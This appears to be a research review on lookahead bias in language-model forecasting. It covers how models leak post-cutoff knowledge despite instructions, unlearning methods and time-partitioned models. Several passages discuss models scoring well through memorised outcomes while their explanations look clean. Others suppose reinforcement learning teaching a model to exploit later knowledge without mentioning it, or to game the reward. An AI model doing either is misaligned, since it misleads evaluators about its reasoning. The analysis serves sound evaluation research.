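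Averaged over the nine models, the direct-answer gap is about 0.071. If that is 52% of the original gap, the original was about 0.137.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues think heavily reported events such as elections are more deeply stored and harder to suppress. If the earlier questions were spread evenly over the six subjects, each subject had only about 33 of them, so the figures for single subjects are rough.

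### Were the later questions simply harder?

To check this, Li and colleagues looked at how human forecasters on Metaculus did in the first two weeks of each question. People scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a difference of only 0.011. They compared this with average model scores of 0.11 under what they describe as simulated ignorance and 0.24 under what they describe as true ignorance.

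Those model scores probably come from the condition without the instruction, because they differ by 0.13, which is close to the original gap of 0.137 and nearly twice the gap that remained under the instruction. The score of 0.11 also matches the one the paper gives elsewhere for models free to use what they know. It is fairer to compare 0.071 with 0.011, and that difference is still large.

The human comparison has a second weakness. People forecast using the news available at the time, while the instructed models had to forecast every question as if it were 1 January 2023. The earlier questions resolved at most 15 months after that date, and the later ones at least two years after it. Even a model with no knowledge of events after 2022 would probably do worse on the later group.

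Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from distance in time. If distance accounts for 0.03, the part due to memory would have fallen from 0.107 to 0.041, and the instruction would have removed 62% of it instead of 48%.

Distance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the instructed models scored about 0.24 on the later questions, the gap of 0.071 means they scored about 0.17 on the earlier ones. People with up-to-date news scored 0.232 on those earlier questions. Models restricted to what was known in January 2023 should not have beaten them by 0.06, especially since the models had no such advantage on the later questions.

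Li and colleagues' best evidence comes from giving two models the same questions. GPT-5.1 has a stated cutoff of September 2024, and they put DeepSeek-V3.2's around the start of 2025. On questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). Because the questions were the same, neither their difficulty nor their distance from the simulated date explains the gap. DeepSeek was also not the better forecaster in general, since it scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21 on questions whose answers neither model could have known.

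This comparison has gaps too. The questions resolved between the dates of the two main groups, so they cannot be among the 477, and Li and colleagues do not report how many there were. DeepSeek's cutoff is also uncertain. Qian and colleagues estimated it as the third quarter of 2024 for economic figures and share prices, but the model could have learned about political events in the following months.

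Li and colleagues plotted scores by quarter with the instruction in place. GPT-5.1's error jumped by about 0.13 after September 2024, and DeepSeek's by about 0.17 after January 2025. The time since January 2023 grows steadily, so it would not cause sudden jumps at two different dates. These checks make a strong case that the models drew on memory despite the instruction, but the 48% figure is much less certain.

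The claim that reasoning models are worse at suppressing what they know is also weakly supported. It rests on a comparison of three reasoning models with six others, but those six include OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which were also trained to reason, and one of these is small. Murphy points out that larger models memorise more facts, so the three reasoning models may have had more knowledge to suppress.

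### Explanations that look clean

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the models' step-by-step explanations for references to anything after the simulated date. When the models were told to ignore later events, GPT-4o found no such references in 98.8% of the explanations from reasoning models and 98.2% of those from other models. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of a sample of 36 explanations.

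The few open violations cannot account for the gap. Even if every one of the remaining 1.2% had improved a Brier score from 0.25 to a perfect 0, the reasoning models' average would have improved by only 0.003, far less than their gap of 0.097 in that condition.

A model's explanation may not reveal whether its forecast relied on knowledge of later events, as one of the printed examples shows. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to estimate the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by 1 January 2024. It wrote that lasting ceasefires within a year are rare, suggested a starting point of 10% to 20%, and finally gave 4%. There was no ceasefire. The drop to 4% may have come from training data that included this outcome, or from evidence already in the news in January 2023.

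Li and colleagues pair this with a question meant to show true ignorance, on whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025. It is a poor example, because Gemini's explanation cited a report of 25 November 2024 that a deal was close. That report appeared almost two years after the simulated date, so the instruction openly failed, and the model evidently had access to news from shortly before the deadline.

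A reference to a later event is good evidence of a leak, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that nothing leaked. Murphy also scanned his models' reasoning for references to later events, but only as an extra check after choosing models whose cutoffs preceded the questions.

### GPT-4o and the economy after 2010

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, told GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, to use no information from after 2010. They asked it for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023 and checked whether each answer was on the correct side of 2.5%, which divides the historical figures roughly in half.

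In the main result, GPT-4o was right for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later quarters. For quarters after its real cutoff, whose figures it could not have known, it was right 40% of the time. The first two percentages hold only when the instruction to ignore later events appeared in the system prompt alone, and the result changed when the user's message repeated it.

| Where the instruction appeared | Correct, 1990 to 2010 | Correct, 2011 to 2023 | Refusals, 2011 to 2023 |
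|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 97.6% of 83 | 98.0% of 50 | 1 |
| User's message only | 98.8% of 83 | 66.7% of 18 | 32 |
| Both | 97.6% of 83 | 69.2% of 13 | 38 |

So a firmer instruction did change GPT-4o's behaviour, mostly by making it refuse. The 40% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only six quarters. In all six, GPT-4o correctly identified whether growth had risen or fallen since the previous quarter.

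A larger test by Lopez-Lira and colleagues gives clearer evidence. They asked GPT-4o for the closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, on every trading day from 1990 to September 2023, and told it each time not to use any knowledge from after the previous day. Its average error was 0.81%, compared with 0.61% without the instruction.

That error alone doesn't prove a leak, since a forecaster who knows yesterday's level can come close by repeating it. For days after GPT-4o's real cutoff, Lopez-Lira and colleagues supplied the two previous closing levels, and the model was off by only 0.64%. It got the direction of the daily change right 54% of the time on those days, compared with 70% on days before the cutoff, when it was told to ignore later events.

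A fixed simulated cutoff makes the leak obvious. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked the model for the index's level on days from 2009 to 2023 and told it to use nothing from after 2015. Its average error was 0.05% through 2015 and 0.03% afterward. No forecaster in 2015 could have predicted the index's level on a given day in 2022 that accurately.

### Why a worse score would not prove forgetting

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that even if a better instruction reduced accuracy on events after the simulated cutoff to an ordinary level, this would not show that the model had produced the forecast a researcher wants.

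The model's actual weights, θ, come from training on text up to its real cutoff. The same training on text up to an earlier date t would have produced weights θₜ. The researcher wants the answer θₜ would give to a question, but can observe only the answer θ gives when the question comes with an instruction to ignore later events. The instruction changes the input and leaves the weights unchanged.

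A correct answer could mean that the instruction worked and the model forecast well, or that the instruction failed and the model recalled the outcome. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have forecast badly or may have used what it knows about the period to imitate what people believed then. Without further assumptions, any answer to the instructed question is compatible with any answer that θₜ might have given, which makes θₜ's answer what economists call non-identified.

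A model that has memorized every outcome can still get an ordinary Brier score. For events with a true chance of 60%, an honest forecaster states 0.60 and gets an average score of 0.24. The model could hide its knowledge by stating 0.51 for events that happened and 0.49 for events that did not. It would then score 0.49², or about 0.24, on every question, matching the honest forecaster's average even though every forecast was on the correct side of 50%.

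The argument concerns only what a model's answers can prove without assumptions, so the answers can still provide weaker evidence. If two groups of questions are equally hard, a much better score on the older group is good evidence of a leak. An error of only 0.03% in predicting a share index's level is even better evidence. Tests like these can show that an instruction failed, but not that it worked. Given this limit, *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on memorisation, rather than a way to remove the memory.

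Li and colleagues recommend avoiding pre-cutoff questions altogether when testing forecasters.

### What an instruction leaves in place

The failures all occur because an instruction changes what a model writes but not the weights that compute the forecast. Training adjusted the same weights on text from all periods, so nothing in them separates knowledge from before 2023 from later knowledge. The model can avoid stating a later fact while what it learned from that fact still affects its probabilities.

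Lopez-Lira and colleagues illustrate this with a 2007 newspaper article about housing. A model trained only on text up to that year might classify its tone as optimistic, while one also trained on text about the 2008 financial crisis might classify it as negative. The later text changes how the second model interprets the article, even though the article contains nothing from after 2007 and the model need not explicitly recall the crisis.

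Gao and colleagues suggest two more specific reasons. Much of the text that models learn from carries no date, so a model may not learn when a fact became available. Developers also may not have included cutoff instructions in the examples they use to teach models to follow instructions. Adding them might improve compliance, though Gao and colleagues did not try it.

People have a similar difficulty, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was.

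Reinforcement learning would work against the instruction, because a model that follows it receives less reward than one that uses its memory. The advantage that remained in Li and colleagues' test, about 0.07, is seven times the 0.01 gained from better judgement in the earlier example of events with a 60% chance. Even if distance in time accounts for half of that advantage, the rest is still larger than the gain from better judgement. None of these experiments trained a model under a cutoff instruction, so it is unknown how quickly training would erode compliance.

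Deducting reward whenever an explanation mentions a later event would do little to enforce the instruction to ignore such events. Over 98% of the explanations in Li and colleagues' test would have passed that check, so the penalty would leave nearly all of the leaked advantage in place. It might also teach the model to use later events without mentioning them.

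## Can later knowledge be removed from a trained model?

Instructing a model to ignore later events does not change its weights. Unlearning tries to remove the effect of certain text, either by changing the weights or by correcting the model's output word by word. If this worked for everything written after 2015, a current model could train on ten years of resolved questions without already knowing the answers.

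### What counts as forgetting

In unlearning research, the forget set is the training text a model should forget, and the retain set is the rest of its training text. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, consider unlearning successful if the changed model's behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a model trained in the same way on the retain set alone. For a past cutoff, the retain set is everything written by the question date, and the model trained on it is θₜ in Lopez-Lira and colleagues' argument.

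By this standard, a model can also fail by forgetting too much, as when it denies that anything happened after the cutoff. *Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) gives the example of making a model forget the 2008 financial crisis to test how well it would have made decisions at the time. If people then saw a 20% chance of a recession, a model that has forgotten too much will give a lower probability. If it gives 5%, its expected Brier score would be 0.18, worse than the 0.16 for a forecast of 20%.

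### Why a date is harder to remove than a book

A developer who wants a model to forget a novel can start with the novel's text. The standard unlearning tests also specify exactly what the model should forget. TOFU, one of the two most common, consists of questions about invented authors, and the forget set is usually about a tenth of the material.

Nobody has a list of everything a model learned from text written after 2016, and the amount is large. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) sorted a sample of about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text by the year a crawler collected each page. Pages collected from 2017 to 2024 made up 76% of the tokens. A model trained on that sample would have to lose the effect of about three-quarters of its training text to return to what was known at the end of 2016.

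Much of the text written after a cutoff date is about earlier years, so a model learns a good deal about 2014 from pages written in 2020. Those pages also teach it grammar, arithmetic and how to weigh evidence, and a model retrained without them would be a worse forecaster. Merchant and Levy want a model that is as capable as the original but knows only what came before the cutoff, and no existing body of text would produce one. A model retrained without the later text is therefore an imperfect standard for judging whether later knowledge has been removed, and it is also expensive to train.

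The hardest problem is that one event affects thousands of others, unlike the plot of a novel, which affects few facts outside the book. A model could lose every report of the Covid-19 pandemic and still retain the facts that the Tokyo Olympics took place in 2021, that airlines needed rescuing and that office rents fell. Any of these would help it answer a question set in late 2019. Even the associations between words change. Faro and colleagues trained a separate model on each two-year period and found that "coronavirus" was most closely associated with "lockdown", "face mask" and "remote working" in the model for 2019 and 2020.

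Questions also have different dates. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, reject weight-editing for financial backtests partly because each model would need a separate round of unlearning for every company and every date. Developers training a forecaster could avoid some of this work by rolling one model back to a date before the oldest question and supplying later background from a frozen corpus, but the model's own knowledge would then be years out of date for the newest questions.

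### Editing the weights

Most weight-editing methods reverse ordinary training. A model normally learns by reducing its loss, which for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that word. To unlearn, a developer raises the loss on the forget set while holding it down on the retain set. In symbols, training minimises

λ × (loss on text to keep) − γ × (loss on text to forget)

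where λ and γ set the balance between the two aims. The simplest version is called gradient ascent.

This objective has no natural stopping point. Suppose a model gives a remembered outcome a probability of 88% (a loss of 0.13), and the retrained model would give it 50% (a loss of 0.69). Once the edited model reaches 50%, the objective still rewards lowering the probability further, even to 1%, where the loss is 4.6. Later methods such as negative preference optimisation (NPO) make smaller updates as the probability falls, but they are not designed to match the retrained model either.

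Luong and Chen applied six unlearning methods to a small Llama model on TOFU, at five learning rates (the size of each training step), and tested how familiar the forgotten text still was to the model. On their scale, a model retrained without that text scores 0, and a model before unlearning scores close to −100. A positive score means that the forgotten text looks less familiar than text the model has never seen. NPO's score rose from −100 to +52 as the learning rate increased. Three other methods already scored above 0 at a middling rate, and another never reached 0. The amount of forgetting therefore depended on the training settings, and the right settings are hard to find without a retrained model for comparison.

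Their own method instead moves the weights part of the way back to where they were before the model learned the forget and retain sets, then briefly retrains on the retain set. Whatever this retraining does not restore must have come from the forget set alone, and the method extrapolates from that remaining change. On TOFU, it came 3.7 times closer to the retrained model, on average, than the next-best method. But it needs a copy of the model from before it learned the forget set. Ordinary pretraining mixes text from all periods, so there is usually no copy from before the model learned from text written after a given date.

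MUSE, the other common benchmark, also scores methods against a retrained model. A developer trains one model on the forget and retain sets and another on the retain set only, then applies the unlearning method to the first. MUSE measures whether the edited model can still continue forgotten passages word for word, answer questions about them, and answer questions about the retained documents. It also includes the familiarity test and measures how a method performs with larger forget sets and repeated unlearning requests. Merchant and Levy summarise such results as a distance from the retrained model, on a scale where the unedited model is at 100%.

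### Divergence decoding

Merchant and Levy's own method leaves the large model's weights alone. They introduced it for finance, in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (Merchant and Levy, 2025). Before a language model picks its next token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it knows. Divergence decoding corrects these scores with two small models, one trained on the material to forget and one on the material to retain:

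adjusted logits = large model + α × (small retain model − small forget model)

A function called softmax then turns the adjusted logits into probabilities. If there are only two tokens, with adjusted logits a and b, the first has probability eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ).

Suppose the first token is the outcome the large model remembers and the second is the alternative. The large model gives them logits of (4, 2), the forget model (3, 1) and the retain model (1, 1). The retain model's logits minus the forget model's are (−2, 0), so the estimated effect of the forgotten material is to give the first token a lead of 2. The strength α determines how much of that lead to subtract.

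| α | Adjusted logits | Probability of the remembered outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 2) | 88% |
| 0.5 | (3, 2) | 73% |
| 1 | (2, 2) | 50% |
| 1.5 | (1, 2) | 27% |

The correction is exact if the two small models differ by as much as the large model differs from its retrained version, but a small model usually learns less. If the forget model had given (2, 1), the adjustment at α = 1 would have left the remembered outcome at 73%. The remaining lead might come from memory that the small model never acquired or from the large model's better judgement. The formula treats both the same way, although a researcher would want to keep the better judgement.

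Another version uses ranks to find the tokens on which the two small models differ most, and stops the large model from producing them. This works for suppressing a name or a passage, but it seems a poor fit for forecasting, where the model should still give the actual outcome a sensible probability.

Merchant and Levy used TOFU to compare both versions with weight-editing methods. Higher is better for all the scores below, and the overall score combines the other three.

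| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Retrained | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Divergence decoding, formula above | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Divergence decoding, by rank | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The version with the formula almost reproduces the retrained model's scores. The rank version scores higher overall than the retrained model, but only because it forgets more. Luong and Chen found the same flaw in a similar combined score, where the best-scoring baseline had also forgotten too much.

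The results were weaker on MUSE, where Merchant and Levy's small models had 1.3 billion weights. Divergence decoding was only slightly better than the best earlier methods on questions about news the model was meant to forget, and it was worse than some of them at preventing word-for-word repetition.

The choice of α is a bigger obstacle for forecasting. On TOFU, the best value was 1.5 when the small models had one billion parameters and 1.2 when they had three billion. On the MUSE questions, it was 0.8 or 1.0, again depending on the small models. Merchant and Levy found these values by comparing many settings with the retrained model, which a researcher trying to simulate a 2016 cutoff would not have. The researcher could instead raise α until the model forecasts old questions no better than new ones, but, as with instructions, that result would not prove that the memory was gone.

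The method takes fairly little extra computation. Two small models with n parameters each increase the computation of a large model with N parameters by about 2n/N, or 20% for a ten-billion-parameter model with two one-billion-parameter helpers. The researcher also needs the large model's logits, which rules out many commercial services. Helpers from the same family as the large model are preferable, because the overall TOFU score fell to between 0.44 and 0.59 with helpers from other families.

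### Mergers and airlines

Merchant and Levy ran two tests on financial knowledge, using Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters as the large model and its 4-billion-parameter version for the helpers. The first concerned company takeovers:

1. They collected 294 large US mergers from 2010 to 2024 and asked both models four times what each buyer had bought that year.
2. They kept deals that the large model named at least three times and the small one at most once. If the small model already knew a deal, training it on that deal would change its logits too little.
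3. They asked the large model to imagine the end of the previous year and suggest two or three companies the buyer might acquire. After this stage 41 deals remained, including Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard.
4. They split the deals into two groups, alternating by date, and trained one helper on each group, using questions and answers that the large model had written.
5. They applied the correction and asked for takeover suggestions again, then swapped the groups.

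The large model named the real targets significantly less often for the deals it was meant to forget. It also lost little general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 77.9% to 77.6% with the formula at α = 2, and to 75.1% with the rank version.

This is evidence that the method can suppress listed facts inside a question about the future, which is more than the standard benchmarks test. It doesn't show that the method can remove everything a model knows about a period. Both groups of deals came from the same years, so the retain helper learned about some events from 2022 while the forget helper learned about others. Merchant and Levy also had to know each outcome in advance to write the training examples. They had no retrained model to show how often a well-informed person at the end of 2021 would have suggested Activision, though the rate was probably above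 zero.

In the second test, the large model built a share portfolio with two stocks from each of several industries. Merchant and Levy wanted to correct its tendency to judge airlines by their older reputations, since the fortunes of Southwest and United had reversed. They trained the forget helper on accounts of the two airlines' results from 2014 to 2016, and the retain helper on accounts from 2022 to 2024. This shifted the model's choices in the intended direction. But the test removed old knowledge in favour of new, which is the opposite of restoring a past cutoff.

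The method is also sensitive to the format of the answer. The large model might write "1." and then a company's name, while a helper gives high probability to a stock symbol or a bullet point at that position. The helpers' logits then mostly reflect layout. If only one helper shares the large model's format, the difference between them can push the output in an arbitrary direction. Merchant and Levy found that their small models easily lost the ability to follow instructions during training, and dealt with this by using examples written by the large model. Such errors have many more chances to occur when a forecaster reasons for several hundred words before writing "0.62". The helpers would also have to adjust the digits of a probability correctly, which is harder than lowering the score of a company's name.

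When they introduce the method, Merchant and Levy describe a more direct test, with one helper model trained on knowledge from before 2010 and the other on knowledge from after 2010. They report no experiment that does this. Such a test would remove the need to list events, but each helper would learn only a small part of what a much larger model remembers.

### Subtracting the model's own memory

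Li, Wang and Ma propose FinCAD, which runs the same model twice, once with the financial data for the decision and once with a prompt designed to bring out what the model has memorized about the company on the decision date. It needs no helpers or list of facts. The adjusted logits are (1 + α) times those from the first run minus α times those from the second. The strength α increases when the model is unusually confident about whether the share price went up or down after that date, and drops to zero otherwise.

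Li, Wang and Ma had models trade shares over 2010 to 2020, which the training data covered, and over 2025, which came after every model's cutoff. With Qwen2.5-14B trading five well-known companies, FinCAD cut returns for the earlier period by 45% on average and barely changed those for 2025. The 2025 result is weak evidence that FinCAD is harmless, because α was zero on most 2025 dates, so the method did nothing on them. On general tests, with α fixed for each model, the change in average accuracy ranged from a gain of 2.2 points to a loss of 4.3, and one model lost 21 points on school mathematics. Some of the lost returns could therefore come from damaged reasoning.

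Li, Wang and Ma's comparison across 11 models is more informative. If FinCAD removes memory, ranking the models by trading performance in the old period should give an order closer to their 2025 ranking. With FinCAD, the average rank correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.85. A stronger instruction to ignore later events lowered it to 0.48, and hiding the companies' names lowered it to 0.55. Eleven models and a single later year are not much evidence, and Li, Wang and Ma present the figures as descriptive. They also say that FinCAD removes only part of the bias.

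This is the closest thing to a forecasting test, but it scored trading decisions rather than probabilities. Li and colleagues found that models forecast old questions too well even when instructed to ignore later knowledge, but they tested only prompts and left open whether unlearning would do better. No test published since then appears to have edited a model's weights and repeated their comparison of Brier scores before and after the cutoff.

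### Does the knowledge come back?

Even if an unlearning method passed that test, training the model to forecast would change its weights again, and a series of experiments suggests that further training can undo unlearning.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines the basic test. Researchers fine-tune an unlearned model (train it a little further) on harmless text that contains none of the removed facts, and check whether those facts return. A model retrained without those facts should not recover them, but unlearned models tend to. The paper attributes this mainly to sentence structure, with more of the forgotten text returning when the new text has a similar form. If that is right, training on forecasting questions could bring back removed facts, since thousands of these questions share a few templates and unlearning data may well use the same ones.

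*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, reports that further training on each set of harmless text reversed the unlearning to some extent, and that text overlapping more with the forgotten material did so more effectively. It also describes an earlier case in which models that had unlearned biosecurity material from medical articles regained some of it after fine-tuning on general-purpose text.

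Unlike training on harmless text, forecasting practice gives the model information about the outcomes, because the reward depends on them. In the closest experiment, which *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) summarises, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, and other forgotten facts came back as well. By analogy, rewarding a model for the right answer about one election in 2018 could revive what it knew about the rest of that year.

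*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that knowledge returns quickly when the model is fine-tuned on the whole forget set. This happened with gradient ascent, NPO and a method that trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. The paper's own method resisted relearning better, though not as well as retraining. Luong and Chen report that their method stays close to the retrained model under deliberate attempts at relearning. Some methods can therefore resist relearning, at least on small benchmarks.

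A possible explanation is that unlearning changes a model's answers but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this for facts learned through fine-tuning. The account does not extend to pretraining, where a forecasting model learns most of what it knows about past events. Knowledge that appears in thousands of pretraining documents might be harder to suppress and quicker to return, but this is a guess.

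Divergence decoding leaves all the original knowledge in the large model, so removing the helpers restores it. Merchant and Levy also trained the large model to imitate its own corrected output, which puts the change into its weights. This version scored 0.73 overall on TOFU. When they sampled its answers many times, the forgotten facts appeared no more often than in the retrained model's answers. This is encouraging, but repeated sampling is a weaker test than further training.

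### Would rewarding correct forecasts restore it?

The relearning experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given text. Outcome-based reinforcement learning instead strengthens whichever of the model's own answers score best. We can only infer whether reinforcement learning would bring suppressed knowledge back.

Suppose a model still recalls the outcome in one answer out of 20 after unlearning, and otherwise gives an honest forecast of 60%. If it answers each question eight times, at least one answer will recall the outcome on about 34% of questions. Even at one answer in 100, the figure is about 8%. The answer that recalls the outcome earns the highest reward in its group of eight, so training makes recall more likely. Recall then appears in more groups, where training can reward it again.

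Later knowledge can distort training even if the model can't openly recall it, since by the arithmetic given earlier, even a five-point tilt towards the truth can earn more reward than better judgement does. An unlearned model's answers may tilt the right way because of something left in its weights, which training could then reinforce. In a retrained model, any such tilt is luck, so training has no consistent pattern to reinforce across questions.

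Divergence decoding has a particular weakness here because its correction stays fixed as training changes the large model. In the two-token example, suppose training raises the large model's logit for the remembered outcome from 4 to 5. The helpers still subtract 2, which leaves logits of (3, 2), so the outcome's probability rises from 50% to 73%.

Forgetting too much would also be unsafe. In the example, α = 1.5 gives every remembered outcome a probability of 27%. Reinforcement learning would reward a model for learning to reverse these probabilities, because it would then state 73% for the true outcome each time and score 0.07, far better than any honest forecaster could on uncertain events.

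The effect may be slower than in the fine-tuning experiments, because a reward is a single number per answer and carries much less information than a text. Each question may also appear only once in training. And if a method has really erased an outcome, the model will produce it only by chance, so there is no memory for the reward to strengthen.

An experiment with small models could settle this. Researchers would train one model on everything and another without the later text, make the first unlearn that text, and then give both the same reinforcement learning on half of the old questions. If the first model improved more than the second on the other half, suppressed knowledge would be the likely cause. *When Forgotten Facts Return* makes this kind of comparison after further training, but it uses databases of linked facts and trains without rewards.

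Unlearning has to hold only while the model trains on old questions. After training, the model will forecast the real future, where knowledge of the recent past is useful and cannot reveal the answer. But training on old questions is also when the reward most strongly encourages the model to recover the removed knowledge, because that knowledge helps it answer correctly.

### Modules that can be switched off

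Because later knowledge is so hard to remove from a trained model, a developer could store it separately from the start. Faro and colleagues split their 100 billion tokens into six two-year periods, from 2013–2014 to 2023–2024, and trained a separate model with 480 million parameters on each. Their system, TiMoE, switches off every model whose period ends after the question's date and averages the remaining models' probabilities for the next word.

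For a question dated January 2019, only the models for 2013 to 2018 would be used, leaving out the other three. None of these models was trained on pages collected after 2018, so they contain no suppressed knowledge from those pages for reinforcement learning to recover. This is a much stronger guarantee than any form of unlearning offers.

On eight general tests, the best versions of TiMoE averaged 49.6% with all six models switched on, compared with 52.5% for one model of the same design trained on all the text. The single-period models averaged 47.8%. For a question from early 2015, TiMoE could use only the first single-period model, which was trained on 8.7 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the total.

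Two-year periods also leave gaps. Under the strict rule, a question dated December 2018 must be answered without any knowledge from 2017 or 2018. Faro and colleagues sometimes describe a looser rule that allows the model for the period containing the question date, but that model was also trained on pages from later in the period. Shorter periods would narrow the gap but leave each model with less training text.

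To test whether TiMoE's answers fit the date in question, the researchers wrote 10,063 multiple-choice questions whose answers change from year to year, with past and future answers among the options. TiMoE was about three percentage points more accurate than ordinary models with three billion parameters, and it chose future answers up to 15% less often. It still chose some, presumably because a model can guess a future answer even if that answer never appeared in its training data.

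These models are all far too small to forecast well. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, even the one trained on all the text scored 29.9%. Nobody knows whether the loss of quality would shrink or grow at the size of a current commercial model. A developer would also have to commit to the design before training began, so it can't be applied to models that already exist. *DatedGPT* (2026), which describes a series of models trained from scratch to successive yearly cutoffs, likewise says of its own approach that freedom from later knowledge "cannot be added after the fact".

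## Can old questions be used without making the model forget?

Since neither instructions nor unlearning reliably removes what a model knows, a researcher can instead change the questions so that remembering doesn't help. The researcher can choose events that the model recalls poorly, add invented events that end the opposite way from the real ones, or hide the names and dates that connect a question to the model's memory.

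### Facts the model knows but has never compared

Lee and colleagues suggest using comparisons to find outcomes that a model recalls poorly. A model may have read two companies' results in separate articles without ever reading which company did better. Suppose the companies grew by 6% and 8% in some past year, and the model recalls each figure with a typical error of 3 percentage points. It will be right more than 99% of the time about whether the second company grew, but only about 68% of the time about which company grew faster, because both errors affect the comparison and the true gap is small.

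This reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it. By giving 68% to the company it remembers as faster, the model improves its average Brier score from 0.25 to about 0.22. That is roughly three times the gain from better judgement in the earlier example.

Comparisons also cancel some hindsight about the period. A model that remembers the 2009 recession will lower its forecasts for both companies, but the memory often does little to help it predict which one did better. However, comparisons give the model no practice at predicting recessions, which was a main reason for wanting older questions.

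Lee and colleagues propose comparing the sales of products released at the same time, the later results of similar companies, or the citation counts of papers from the same conference. How well models recall such comparisons depends on the subject. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two US share indices had done better in a given month before its cutoff, it was right 83% to 87% of the time, compared with 79% to 83% when they asked whether a single index had risen or fallen. These indices are among the most widely reported numbers in the world, so choosing obscure subjects may do more to prevent recall than asking for comparisons.

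A model can recall the answers even to obscure questions once the prompt contains evidence. In the June 2025 version of their paper, Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the month-end share prices of small companies. Its answers were on the correct side of the previous month's price only 46.6% of the time, but this rose to 74.6% when the prompt included the prices of the two previous months. The rise is partly because, without a recent price, the model's typical error of 18% was larger than most monthly changes. But a forecaster who knew only the two previous prices should be right about half the time, as GPT-4o roughly was on daily index levels from after its cutoff.

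A forecasting prompt normally supplies this kind of context. A researcher who selects questions the model recalls poorly should therefore test recall with the same documents the model will see in training, because the documents may help the model recall an answer it could not recall from the question alone.

### Predicting which research idea did better

Lee and colleagues' main example is *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025). A model is given a research goal and descriptions of two methods, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and predicts which one scored better on a set of standard tests. Wen and colleagues built the dataset from conference papers, using a language model to extract the methods and results and to write descriptions that left the results out. They paired methods only within the same paper and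 chose the winner by majority over at least three tests.

They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs from before 1 June 2024, which they give as its cutoff, then tested it on 1,585 later pairs. (Lee and colleagues say the study used 7,000 pairs and open-source models.) The model saw each pair in both orders, and its answer counted as correct only if it picked the winner both times. A model guessing at random would score 25% if it guessed afresh each time and 50% if it kept its first guess.

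GPT-4.1 scored about 51% before training and 77% afterwards, with help from a system that searched earlier papers. On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system scored 64.4%, while the majority view of five human experts was right 48.9% of the time.

Wen and colleagues guarded against recall in three ways. Every test pair included at least one method published after the cutoff, and the search system returned only papers from before the cutoff. They also tested the system on 33 pairs from unpublished research, where it scored 63.6%. With so few pairs, the standard error is about eight percentage points, so this result alone does not rule out guessing.

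None of these precautions applies to the training pairs. The untrained models scored about 50% on the test pairs, whose outcomes they could not have read. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't remember such comparisons, but it doesn't show whether they remember the training pairs. Wen and colleagues do not report how well GPT-4.1 could already answer the 6,000 training pairs. It may have remembered some, because each pair came from a single paper whose results table printed the comparison.

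The experiment still gives the best evidence so far that old questions can teach a model something about later ones. Either GPT-4.1 remembered few of the training outcomes, or remembered outcomes do less harm in supervised fine-tuning, which Wen and colleagues used, than in reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability the model gives to the correct label. If the model remembers the outcome and already gives that label 99%, the probability can barely rise, so training on that question should change the weights very little.

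Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, using its own explanations that had reached the right answer. The trained model was only 48% accurate on later pairs. They suspect that the explanations were poor because the model was close to guessing. If it remembered some of the outcomes, selecting explanations by their answers would also have favoured those that merely justified a remembered answer. This matters for forecasting because training there usually rewards written reasoning.

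A comparison with GPT-3.5 offers weak evidence that memory did not badly spoil the training. GPT-3.5's cutoff was September 2021 and most of the papers were newer, so it could have remembered few of the outcomes. If memory were a serious problem, GPT-3.5 should have gained more than GPT-4.1. It gained less, improving from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to its weaker reasoning and older knowledge of the field, either of which could hide an effect of memory.

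### Does the skill carry over to other forecasts?

Lee and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that it was an open question whether training on poorly recalled events improves forecasting in general. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) tests a narrower kind of transfer. Its 11,488 pairs of methods come from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods by test score. In many pairs, the two methods come from different papers, which fits Lee and colleagues' idea better because a model may have been trained on both papers but not on a comparison of them. However, the website did list the scores together.

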